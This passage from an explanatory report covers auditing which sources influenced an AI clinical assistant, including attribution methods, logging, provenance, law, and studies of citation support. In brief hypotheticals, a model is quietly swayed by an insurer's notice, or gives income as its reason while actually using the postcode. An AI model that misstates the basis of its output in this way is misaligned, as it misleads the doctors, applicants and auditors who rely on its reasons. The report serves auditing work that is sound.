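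Randomization checks test whether an explanation depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed them for image models. The check replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. Some popular methods failed this check. A text search that links claim 1 to the lab report because both contain "28" would also fail, since it measures whether the report supports the claim and would give the same result for any model.

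A score can pass a randomization check and still be wrong, because the check only tests whether the score depends on the model's weights. An auditor without access to the weights could run a rougher version of the check by scoring claim 1 against another patient's files. None of those files should get a large positive score for the number 28.

### Measures that favor certain methods

To choose between methods, we need a way to measure their quality, and most measures resemble some of the methods they are used to evaluate. These are Trinh and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The first two measures use questions about Wikipedia articles, and the last uses the cybersecurity questions.

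| Method | Log-probability drop after removing the top source | LDS | Score based on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, scores best on the measure that removes one source. ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, scores best on LDS, which tests predictions about random removals. TokenShapley, which doesn't use the answer's probability, comes last on both. One exception to this pattern is that ContextCite also had larger drops than AttriBoT on Llama-3-8B.

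Trinh and colleagues designed the measure in the last column to avoid this problem. It uses the accuracy of the model's answers instead of their probability. One part, sufficiency, is the share of the context's benefit that the model keeps when it reads only the top-ranked passages. The other, necessity, is the share it loses without them. The score is the geometric mean:

score = √(sufficiency × necessity)

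TracLLM had the highest score in seven of nine comparisons. However, the version in this study scores each passage partly by how likely the answer is when the model reads only that passage, which is close to the test for sufficiency. So this measure may also favor a method that resembles it.

These measures are still useful when an auditor wants to know what happens if a file is removed, because agreement with actual removals is then the right standard. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone uses that agreement to argue that a method has found something more, such as where the model got its knowledge.

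Some measures of attribution methods can also be unfair in a less obvious way. They turn each word's attribution score into its chance of staying in the text, then check how closely the model's new prediction matches the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method with an average score of 0.8 then keeps about 80% of the words, while one with an average of 0.4 keeps about 40%. The first method may look better just because it leaves more text.

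Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.64 and 0.36 into 0.8 and 0.6, which raises their average from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing their order. After this correction, no method was consistently best at picking out words that were sufficient for the prediction. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when they removed the highest-scoring words instead.

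### Contexts with holes

Another weakness of removal tests is that text with missing words may be unlike any of the model's usual input. The output may then change because the text is damaged rather than because information was lost.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They altered 10% to 50% of the words in sentences from film reviews, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted a sentence as abnormal if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

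| Change to the important words | Abnormal sentences |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 20–81% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 93–100% |
| Hide them from the model's attention | 63–81% |
| Have another language model rewrite them | 1–11% |

These figures are for the general-purpose version of Gemma, trained to follow instructions. For a version trained specifically to classify the reviews, the share stayed below 3% for every type of change. The type of change also affected which attribution method looked best. On the general-purpose version, three rewriting models produced similar rankings of the methods, while deletion and placeholders produced inconsistent rankings.

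*AttributionLab* (2023) found a related problem in image networks built so that the researchers knew which pixels mattered. Tests based on altering pixels agreed much less with this known answer when the altered images were unlike anything the network had seen.

One drawback of rewriting, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note, is that the rewriting model may exploit a quirk of the model under test. They also tried the approach only on classification tasks.

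Removing a whole file is milder than deleting half the words in a sentence, so the problem is probably smaller for an audit that works with files. It is still worth trying a natural edit, such as changing the kidney value from 28 to 75 in both the lab report and the discharge letter, which leaves two ordinary documents. But this edit shows what the assistant would advise if the patient's kidneys were healthier, while removal shows what it would advise if nobody had supplied the value.

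### When methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. In many such disagreements, the methods compute different quantities, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do for the lab report, so their results do not contradict each other.

The paper recommends a few checks before reporting that two methods disagree. Both methods should score the same output, divide the input into the same pieces, and use the same kind of removal and the same neutral input for comparison. Each result should also be close to what the method gives with much more computation. For example, if two runs of ContextCite with 32 removals rank the files differently, the auditor should try 256 removals before looking for a deeper explanation.

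*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that each attribution method needs testing against the question it was meant to answer. It describes a common mistake, the self-attribution fallacy, in which someone reads scores for the model's own earlier words as if they were scores for the prompt.

The paper also reports that integrated gradients scores can fail to add up to the total change in the output of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. As the method gradually introduces the text, the choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly, causing the mismatch. Holding the choice fixed made the gap much smaller. An auditor can check for this problem by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the output. If the scores sum to 2.1 when the actual change is 3.9, their sizes are unreliable, although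 the ranking may still be useful.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 ways of tracing outputs to training data. Methods of the same type, such as two based on gradients or two based on shared words, agreed closely with each other but much less with methods of other types. Two similar methods may therefore point to the same document only because they share a bias.

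Attribution scores can also mislead when inputs contain overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. For example, one version of the clinical assistant might take the kidney value mainly from the lab report and the next mainly from the letter, while giving equally good advice. An auditor therefore can't count on the two sources keeping the same order after a model update.

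### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Another theorem concerns what anyone can infer from a score, even a perfectly computed one. It is the result about complete and linear methods mentioned earlier with integrated gradients, and it comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a kidney value of 31 would have changed the advice, and has a score for the value 28 compared with a healthy value of 90. Here are two possible models, with the log-probability each gives to "lower the dose":

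| Kidney value | Model that lowers the dose below 30 | Model that lowers the dose below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 31 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| 28 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A complete method's scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for the neutral input. Only the kidney value differs between the two inputs here, so its score is −0.1 − (−4.0) = 3.9 in both models. However, a kidney value of 31 would reverse the first model's advice but not the second's, and the auditor cannot tell from the score which model they have.

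The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if the inputs act independently, each gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways an output might respond when one input changes, there are models that respond in those two ways and get the same score for that input. Any test that uses only the scores then satisfies

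sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that none exists. If you guess by flipping a coin, the two add up to 1.

The theorem therefore concerns questions such as "Would the advice change if this number were slightly higher?" and "Does the model respond to this input at all?" Increasing an input with a positive score may not increase the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results.

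The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out or plain gradients, because their scores are not complete. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. The theorem also assumes that an input can take a range of values, so it doesn't directly apply to a file that is either present or absent. Shapley values can still mislead for such files, as they do for A and B.

The proof shows that misleading models exist, but not that every real model is misleading. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as gradients, did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

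These experiments did not include language models, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh got similar results with them. Using the version of Gemma trained on film reviews, they measured what share of a sentence's words they had to rewrite to reverse the model's classification, up to a limit of 50%. The share averaged 44–46% when they chose the words using integrated gradients or a version of SHAP, about the same as when they chose words at random. It averaged 32–36% when they used the size of the gradient.

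An auditor can avoid the theorem's limitation by testing the specific change. To find out what the assistant would advise for a value of 31, the auditor changes the value to 31 in both files and runs the model again. This shows how this model behaves, so it doesn't matter that other models could have the same scores.

One such run covers only one value. To look for any effect within a range, the auditor can try n random values and report an effect only if one appears. There are then no false alarms, and the chance of finding an effect that exists is at least

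1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the smallest share of the range in which the effect would show up. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate q from the size of the effect that matters and a limit on how fast the output can change. If q is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number rises quickly when several inputs can change together, and their example with ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs.

An auditor usually has a short list of changes that matter, such as a value just above the threshold or a revised guideline, so a few comparisons may be enough. Testing how a change affects the recommendation requires the model to write a new answer each time, because its original answer repeats the old kidney value.

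## What must be recorded to trace a recommendation later, and what does the law require?

All the removals and edits described so far require the auditor to have the original files and the same model. But an audit may begin months after the recommendation, for example when a patient complains. By then the hospital may have corrected the lab report, adopted a new guideline and switched to a newer model. The tests the auditor can still run depend on what the system saved when it made the recommendation.

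### What to save

| Record | Question it answers in the clinical example |
|---|---|
| Each artifact in the version the assistant read, with a fingerprint | Was the kidney value 28 at the time, or did someone change it later? |
| Search results, including passages the software rejected or cut off | Did the search find the guideline's exceptions? |
| The assembled context, word for word | In what order, and with what instructions, did the model read the files? |
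| The model's version and settings | Which model should the auditor test, and how did the software pick each token? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the assistant request from the records system, and what came back? |
| The full output, including any reasoning trace | What did the model write on the way to its advice? |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing the kidney value from 28 to 29 would produce a completely different code. If the hospital saved the hash with the recommendation, the auditor can compute the hash of the archived lab report, compare the two, and be practically certain whether the file is the same. A hash can't restore a lost file, so the hospital has to keep the file too. It should also store the hashes where the people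 who run the assistant can't edit them, since anyone who can replace both a file and its hash can make them match.

Recording rejected search results helps auditors tell apart the possible causes of an omission. Suppose the full guideline has an exception for patients like this one, and the assistant's advice leaves it out. The search program may have missed the passage, or ranked it sixth when the software passes only the top five to the model. The software may also have cut the passage because the context was too long. If none of these happened, the model received the passage but failed to apply it. The hospital would fix the search settings in the first three cases and focus on the model in the last.

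It is safer to save the exact text that went to the model, because the files alone are not enough to rebuild it. The software adds instructions and earlier messages, arranges everything in some order, and converts documents to plain text, which can scramble a table of doses. The log also needs the model's exact version, because commercial providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version is current.

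Even a complete log shows only which files could have influenced the recommendation, so it is most useful for ruling files out. If the assistant gives a wrong kidney value and another patient's report is not in the saved context, the assistant didn't copy the value from that report in this run. This reasoning fails if the software logs the context before a later step adds or drops a file.

### Why a replay may fail

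The most serious obstacle is that the model may no longer be available. Providers retire old versions, and tests on a replacement show only how the replacement uses the files. A hospital that runs an open model can archive the weights. One that relies on a commercial model could run the main removal tests on the day of an important recommendation and save the scores.

Random sampling is less of a problem, because removal tests can score the saved answer instead of generating a new one. When an auditor needs new answers, they can vary slightly even if the software always picks the most probable token, because servers process requests in groups and round numbers differently between groups.

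Some commercial interfaces return no probabilities. The auditor then has to generate many answers and count how often each recommendation appears, and the number needed depends on the size of the effect. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level requires

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers under each condition. If the assistant recommends a lower dose in 90% of runs with the insurer's notice and 50% without it, about 17 answers of each kind will do. If the rates are 90% and 88%, it takes about 3,800. An audit of this kind can find a decisive influence but will usually miss a slight one.

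If the model wrote out its reasoning before giving advice, the probability of the advice depends on that reasoning as well as on the files. An auditor who has only a summary of the reasoning can't recreate the original context, so any probabilities the model returns will be wrong for that run. If the provider withholds the weights, the auditor also can't use most of the methods that look inside the model.

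### When an agent rereads its own notes

An agent can act on information long after reading it. Suppose the clinical assistant reads the insurer's notice (E) in March and saves a note to itself: "Prefer the lower dose for this patient." In June it rereads the note and recommends the lower dose. The June context contains the note but not the insurer's notice. A removal test would show that the note affected the recommendation, but nothing in the June log would connect the note to the insurer.

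A provenance graph records these connections. Each file, note, message and answer is a node, and the system adds a link whenever it uses one item to produce another. Here the path would run from the notice to the March note and then to the June recommendation. Each step's record needs the same details as before, including the model version, since the model may have changed between March and June.

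The graph can also help determine whether the discharge letter (B) is independent evidence of the kidney value, which removal tests could not do. If the hospital's software recorded that it filled in the letter's value from the lab report (A), the two files count as one measurement.

But a link still shows only a possible influence. The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV standard, a common format for provenance records, has one relation for a process that used an item and another for an item derived from an earlier one. Its rules do not allow software to infer derivation from use, because a process can read a file and produce something that does not depend on it. To test whether the notice influenced the June advice, the auditor would have the March model rewrite its note without the notice, then give the new note to the June model.

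### Recovering who wrote what without a log

Sometimes people paste an agent's text into an email or a report, and its connection to the system's records is lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a way for an auditor to recover which agent wrote each part of a text from the text alone.

Each agent has a secret key, and the software uses it to nudge the agent's choice of words. Before each token, the key and the last few tokens determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary. The software then slightly raises the probabilities at some places in that order and lowers them at others, following a fixed pattern that belongs to the agent. Readers don't notice anything. An auditor who holds all the keys can repeat the shuffling for each agent and check how well the actual tokens fit that agent's pattern. One token reveals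 very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

score(agent, position t) = (1/w) × Σ fit(agent, token j), for j from t to t + w − 1

The agent with the highest score is the likely author at that point. The method marks a boundary between authors wherever the highest-scoring agent changes.

Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 19–32% for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the wording as evidence. The fairest comparison is with two existing watermarking schemes, which also hide a signal in the text. The researchers adapted these by giving each agent its own key, and IET beat the better one by only about 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting. Its advantage was much larger for recovering which agents' passages followed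 one another. On two sets of mathematics problems, the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy from adding the signal to Llama-3.1-8B's output.

They also tested whether the recovered names help to find the agent responsible for a failure. A language model read the transcript in one of three ways and named the agent at fault:

| How the model read the transcript | Complete transcript | Names removed | Names removed, then recovered with IET |
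|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| Step by step | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| By repeated halving | 44% | 0% | 22% |

IET clearly helps here, but the answer was still wrong about three times out of four. With the names removed, accuracy in identifying the step where things went wrong rose only slightly, from 3–10% to 4–15%.

The method works only if every agent adds its signal while writing, and a hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't change how that model picks its tokens. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues do not address attempts to remove or forge it. An attribution audit is meant to trace a sentence to the file it came from, but IET could show only which agent wrote it. If IET showed that a billing agent wrote the sentence about the dose, that would be a good reason to look at what that agent had read. If a second agent had reworded the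 sentence, the text would carry the second agent's signal.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Several laws and rules require something close to an audit trail or an explanation, but they differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not yet applicable | Records |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Not yet applicable | Instructions for interpreting outputs and logs |
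| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applicable since August 2026, with uncertain effect | The AI system's role in a decision |
| EU data protection law, after case C-203/22 | In force | Influence |
| US credit rules (Regulation B) | In force | Influence, and records |
| US FDA criterion for clinical software | In force, with new guidance from January 2026 | Mainly support |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems have uses listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

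Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. That list includes the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify which data other systems must record. A log might therefore satisfy Article 12 but omit both the rejected search results and the assembled context, which would make it of little use for tracing one recommendation. Articles 19 and 26 also require companies to keep the logs for only six months in most cases, so an audit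 that starts a year later might find none.

*Article 13*, in the Commission's text, requires the instructions that come with the system to help the organization using it interpret its output and, where relevant, collect and read the logs. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. This doesn't require a provider to show which files support or influenced a particular recommendation.

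Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. If the clinical assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside approval before sale, the later date applies. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

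*Article 86*, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could arguably meet the first requirement by explaining that a loan officer read the system's recommendation and followed it, without explaining what influenced the recommendation. The second requirement might cover that too, depending on how courts read it.

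Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. The practical effect of Article 86 is unclear because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for systems already on the market would also exempt them from Article 86. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not help a patient whose dosing assistant is high-risk only as a medical device.

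### Explaining automated credit decisions

European data protection law already has a stronger requirement. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

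The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to learn which of their personal data were used, and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the company must explain what influenced the result. A plausible reason found afterwards in the customer's file would not meet this requirement, even if the file fully supports it.

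The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An auditor can answer this kind of question by changing an input and running the system again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that auditors cannot rely on some popular attribution scores to answer it. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A long table of attribution scores would probably fail for the same reason. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

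The ruling does not specify which logs companies must keep, but a company that has not saved the data and the model version will struggle to explain an old decision. The ruling applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably does not cover a dosing assistant whose advice a doctor reviews. The line is not always clear, since the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

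Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people to the reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so this rule too is about what influenced the decision. If a language model rejects an application because of the applicant's postcode but writes that income was too low, the notice is wrong even if the income is low.

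The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, and the choice can matter. One way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely qualified, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history:

| | Income | Credit history | Largest shortfall |
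|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 10 | |
| Average of those who barely qualified | 30 | 22 | Credit history (12) |
| Average of all applicants | 36 | 24 | Income (16) |

Both comparisons are acceptable, but they rank different reasons first. Rankings from integrated gradients and similar methods can also change with the comparison, because their scores depend on the neutral input.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application and other recorded information used to evaluate it, generally for 25 months for consumer credit. This requirement is more specific for tracing than Article 12, because it covers the inputs to an individual decision.

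### When clinicians can review the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are part of the statute.

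Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, gives the criteria in full. The software must not process medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's judgment. The fourth criterion is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. According to the law firm Katten, this means the software should describe its inputs and their quality, explain its methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and show patient-specific information. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

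The clinical assistant might qualify. The guidance lists single lab results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines as medical information. The assistant gives only one recommendation, which the FDA would ordinarily treat as a reason to regulate it. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A maker can still sell software that fails the fourth criterion, but must follow the rules for devices.

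The criterion mainly concerns whether the evidence supports the recommendation. A doctor who can open the lab report, the guideline and the medication list can judge whether the dose should be lower without knowing how the model arrived at its advice. Being able to check the evidence serves the stated aim of keeping doctors from relying primarily on the software, provided they have time to look at it. But if the insurer's notice had led the model to recommend the lower dose, the doctor could review all three files, agree with the advice and never learn about the notice. One could argue that "the basis" of a recommendation means what it was actually based on, in which case the software would have to show the notice too.

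## Do links to sources help people catch wrong recommendations?

Links to sources protect a patient only if the linked pages support the advice and the doctor reads them. Researchers have tested whether the pages support the advice by following links in products that people use. They have also observed readers to see whether they read the linked pages.

### Early audits in medicine and law

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Their software, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements, downloads the linked pages, and uses a language model to judge whether any page supports each statement. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported,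 and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), used five models and 1,200 questions. The automated judge agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statements, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. GPT-4 with web search did best. Almost all its links worked, and the linked pages supported 69% of its statements. They supported every statement in 54% of its answers. That share was close to 80% for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% for questions based on Reddit posts, which are probably closer to what patients ask.

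These failures were concentrated in certain answers, including the more than 20% that came with no sources at all. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer, so if each had an independent 69% chance of support, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported. The actual share was much higher, partly because of this concentration. A reader can see at once that an answer has no sources, but it takes much more work to discover that a linked page doesn't contain the claim.

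*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 preregistered questions in spring 2024. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated more often than all three.

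LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in that the links lead to real documents. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. The case exists and is on the right topic, so a lawyer would have to read it to find the mistake.

Westlaw's tool stated several rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, so lawyers had no link to check where they most needed one. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad sources also removes the easiest way to catch the error.

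### Audits from 2026

The models in those studies are now old, but later audits have found the same gap between a working link and a supported claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links, using 130 research questions. They then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgments. These are the results for five of the models:

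| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will nearly always be reassured. Readers can spot a source that doesn't support the claim only by comparing the claim with the text.

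The share of claims supported by their citations also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the drop to information overload. Their scoring method may also contribute, because it compares a claim with one cited page at a time. If the clinical assistant correctly cited the lab report, the guideline and the medication list for its advice to lower the dose, this method could record three failures, since no single file justifies the advice. Models that read more pages probably write more claims that depend on several sources together.

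Invented links are a smaller problem, because readers would notice that they don't open and software can remove most dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 5–18% of links from ten models and research agents did not open. For 3–13% of links, the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no record of the page either. Rao and colleagues treat these as invented, although some may be real pages that the archive never saved. In a separate test on questions from experts, medicine was a weak field, where 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not open, compared with 7% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving these three models a tool to test their own links brought confirmed dead links below 1%.

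A claim may have a source even when the linked page doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a report. In AI-Q, one of the three, 85% of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of those errors were statements that nothing in the agent's input fully supported. In the rest, the agent had read supporting text, but the citations were missing or incomplete. A doctor who follows a link and finds no support might therefore reject advice that has good support elsewhere. These figures are approximate because the study's automated judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

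Hirsch and colleagues also tried telling the assembling agent not to use information without a citation, and giving it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. These two simple remedies raised the share of fully supported claims by about five percentage points without making the reports worse.

### Google's AI Overviews

Audits of the same product can give very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The most common failure was omission, which presumably means that the page did not mention the claim rather than that it contradicted it.

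The AI company Oumi checked whole answers instead, in an analysis for *The New York Times*. It used 4,326 searches from a benchmark of factual questions and found that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land. But the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. Google called the method flawed and pointed to problems in the benchmark, according to Particle News.

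The 11% and the 56% are easier to reconcile than they look. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with seven claims has at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.89⁷ = 0.56

The two studies also used different searches and different judges, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a hospital comparing products should ask whether a vendor's figure is for single claims or whole answers.

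Xu and colleagues also found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether the answer represented it correctly, so an assistant can describe a poor source accurately or misreport a good one. For this reason, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, treats as separate questions whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from a claim to the reliability of its source.

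### Do readers open the links?

Links to sources mostly don't help people catch wrong recommendations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 303 lay people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's short answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had matched to the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions.

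In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). This probably overstates how often people read the sources, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than those who saw one.

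People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations did no better than one. The effect was small, since the number of citations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, based on the reported statistics. The analysis also seems to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

According to the paper's summary, random citations also raised trust, but the evidence for this is less clear. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The direct comparison with uncited answers includes only answers whose random citations someone had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust (the average rating was 7.55 for these answers and 7.73 for uncited ones). A cautious reading is that a citation can raise trust somewhat even if nobody reads the source,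 but that an irrelevant citation doesn't detectably raise trust once someone has looked at it.

Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. People may check the answers they already doubt, which is how Ding and colleagues explain the result, so it doesn't show that checking lowers trust. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether citations helped anyone catch a mistake.

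People seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical summaries, cites earlier research showing that users rarely check a summary against its sources. They also click fewer ordinary search results when a summary appears, so they are less likely to see a page that contradicts it.

### Do attribution displays help?

Displaying attribution scores could direct a reader to the few passages that matter. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer science undergraduates tried a web application that shows three kinds of analysis of a language model. One is a heatmap of how strongly each input token influenced each output token. A separate AI model writes an explanation of each chart.

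Participants rated the heatmap lowest in the study for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and described it as confusing. They preferred interactive displays, such as a three-dimensional map that placed their prompt among similar tasks. Yet novices answered an average of 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%.

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the application helped novices understand the analyses almost as well as experienced users. The study had no group without the AI-written explanations, so novices may have scored well because the questions were easy. With 18 people and scores close to the maximum, the study also had little chance of detecting a real difference between novices and experienced users. Nobody had to find an error in the model's output, so the results don't show whether a heatmap would help a doctor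 notice bad advice.

The written explanations were not always right either. Automated checks confirmed 181 of 204 claims about the attribution heatmaps, or 89%. Some of the confirmed claims go beyond what the scores show. One explanation described a high score for a full stop as a sign that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". The checker confirmed the score, but the score doesn't establish what the model recognized. A reader who finds the heatmap confusing may rely on the explanation beside it, which is a second AI-written text to verify.

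There is better evidence that precise links save time. In Slobodkin and colleagues' study, reviewers checked answers faster when the answers cited selected passages instead of whole documents. But the two systems being compared also wrote different answers, and the study did not test whether the faster reviewers caught more mistakes.

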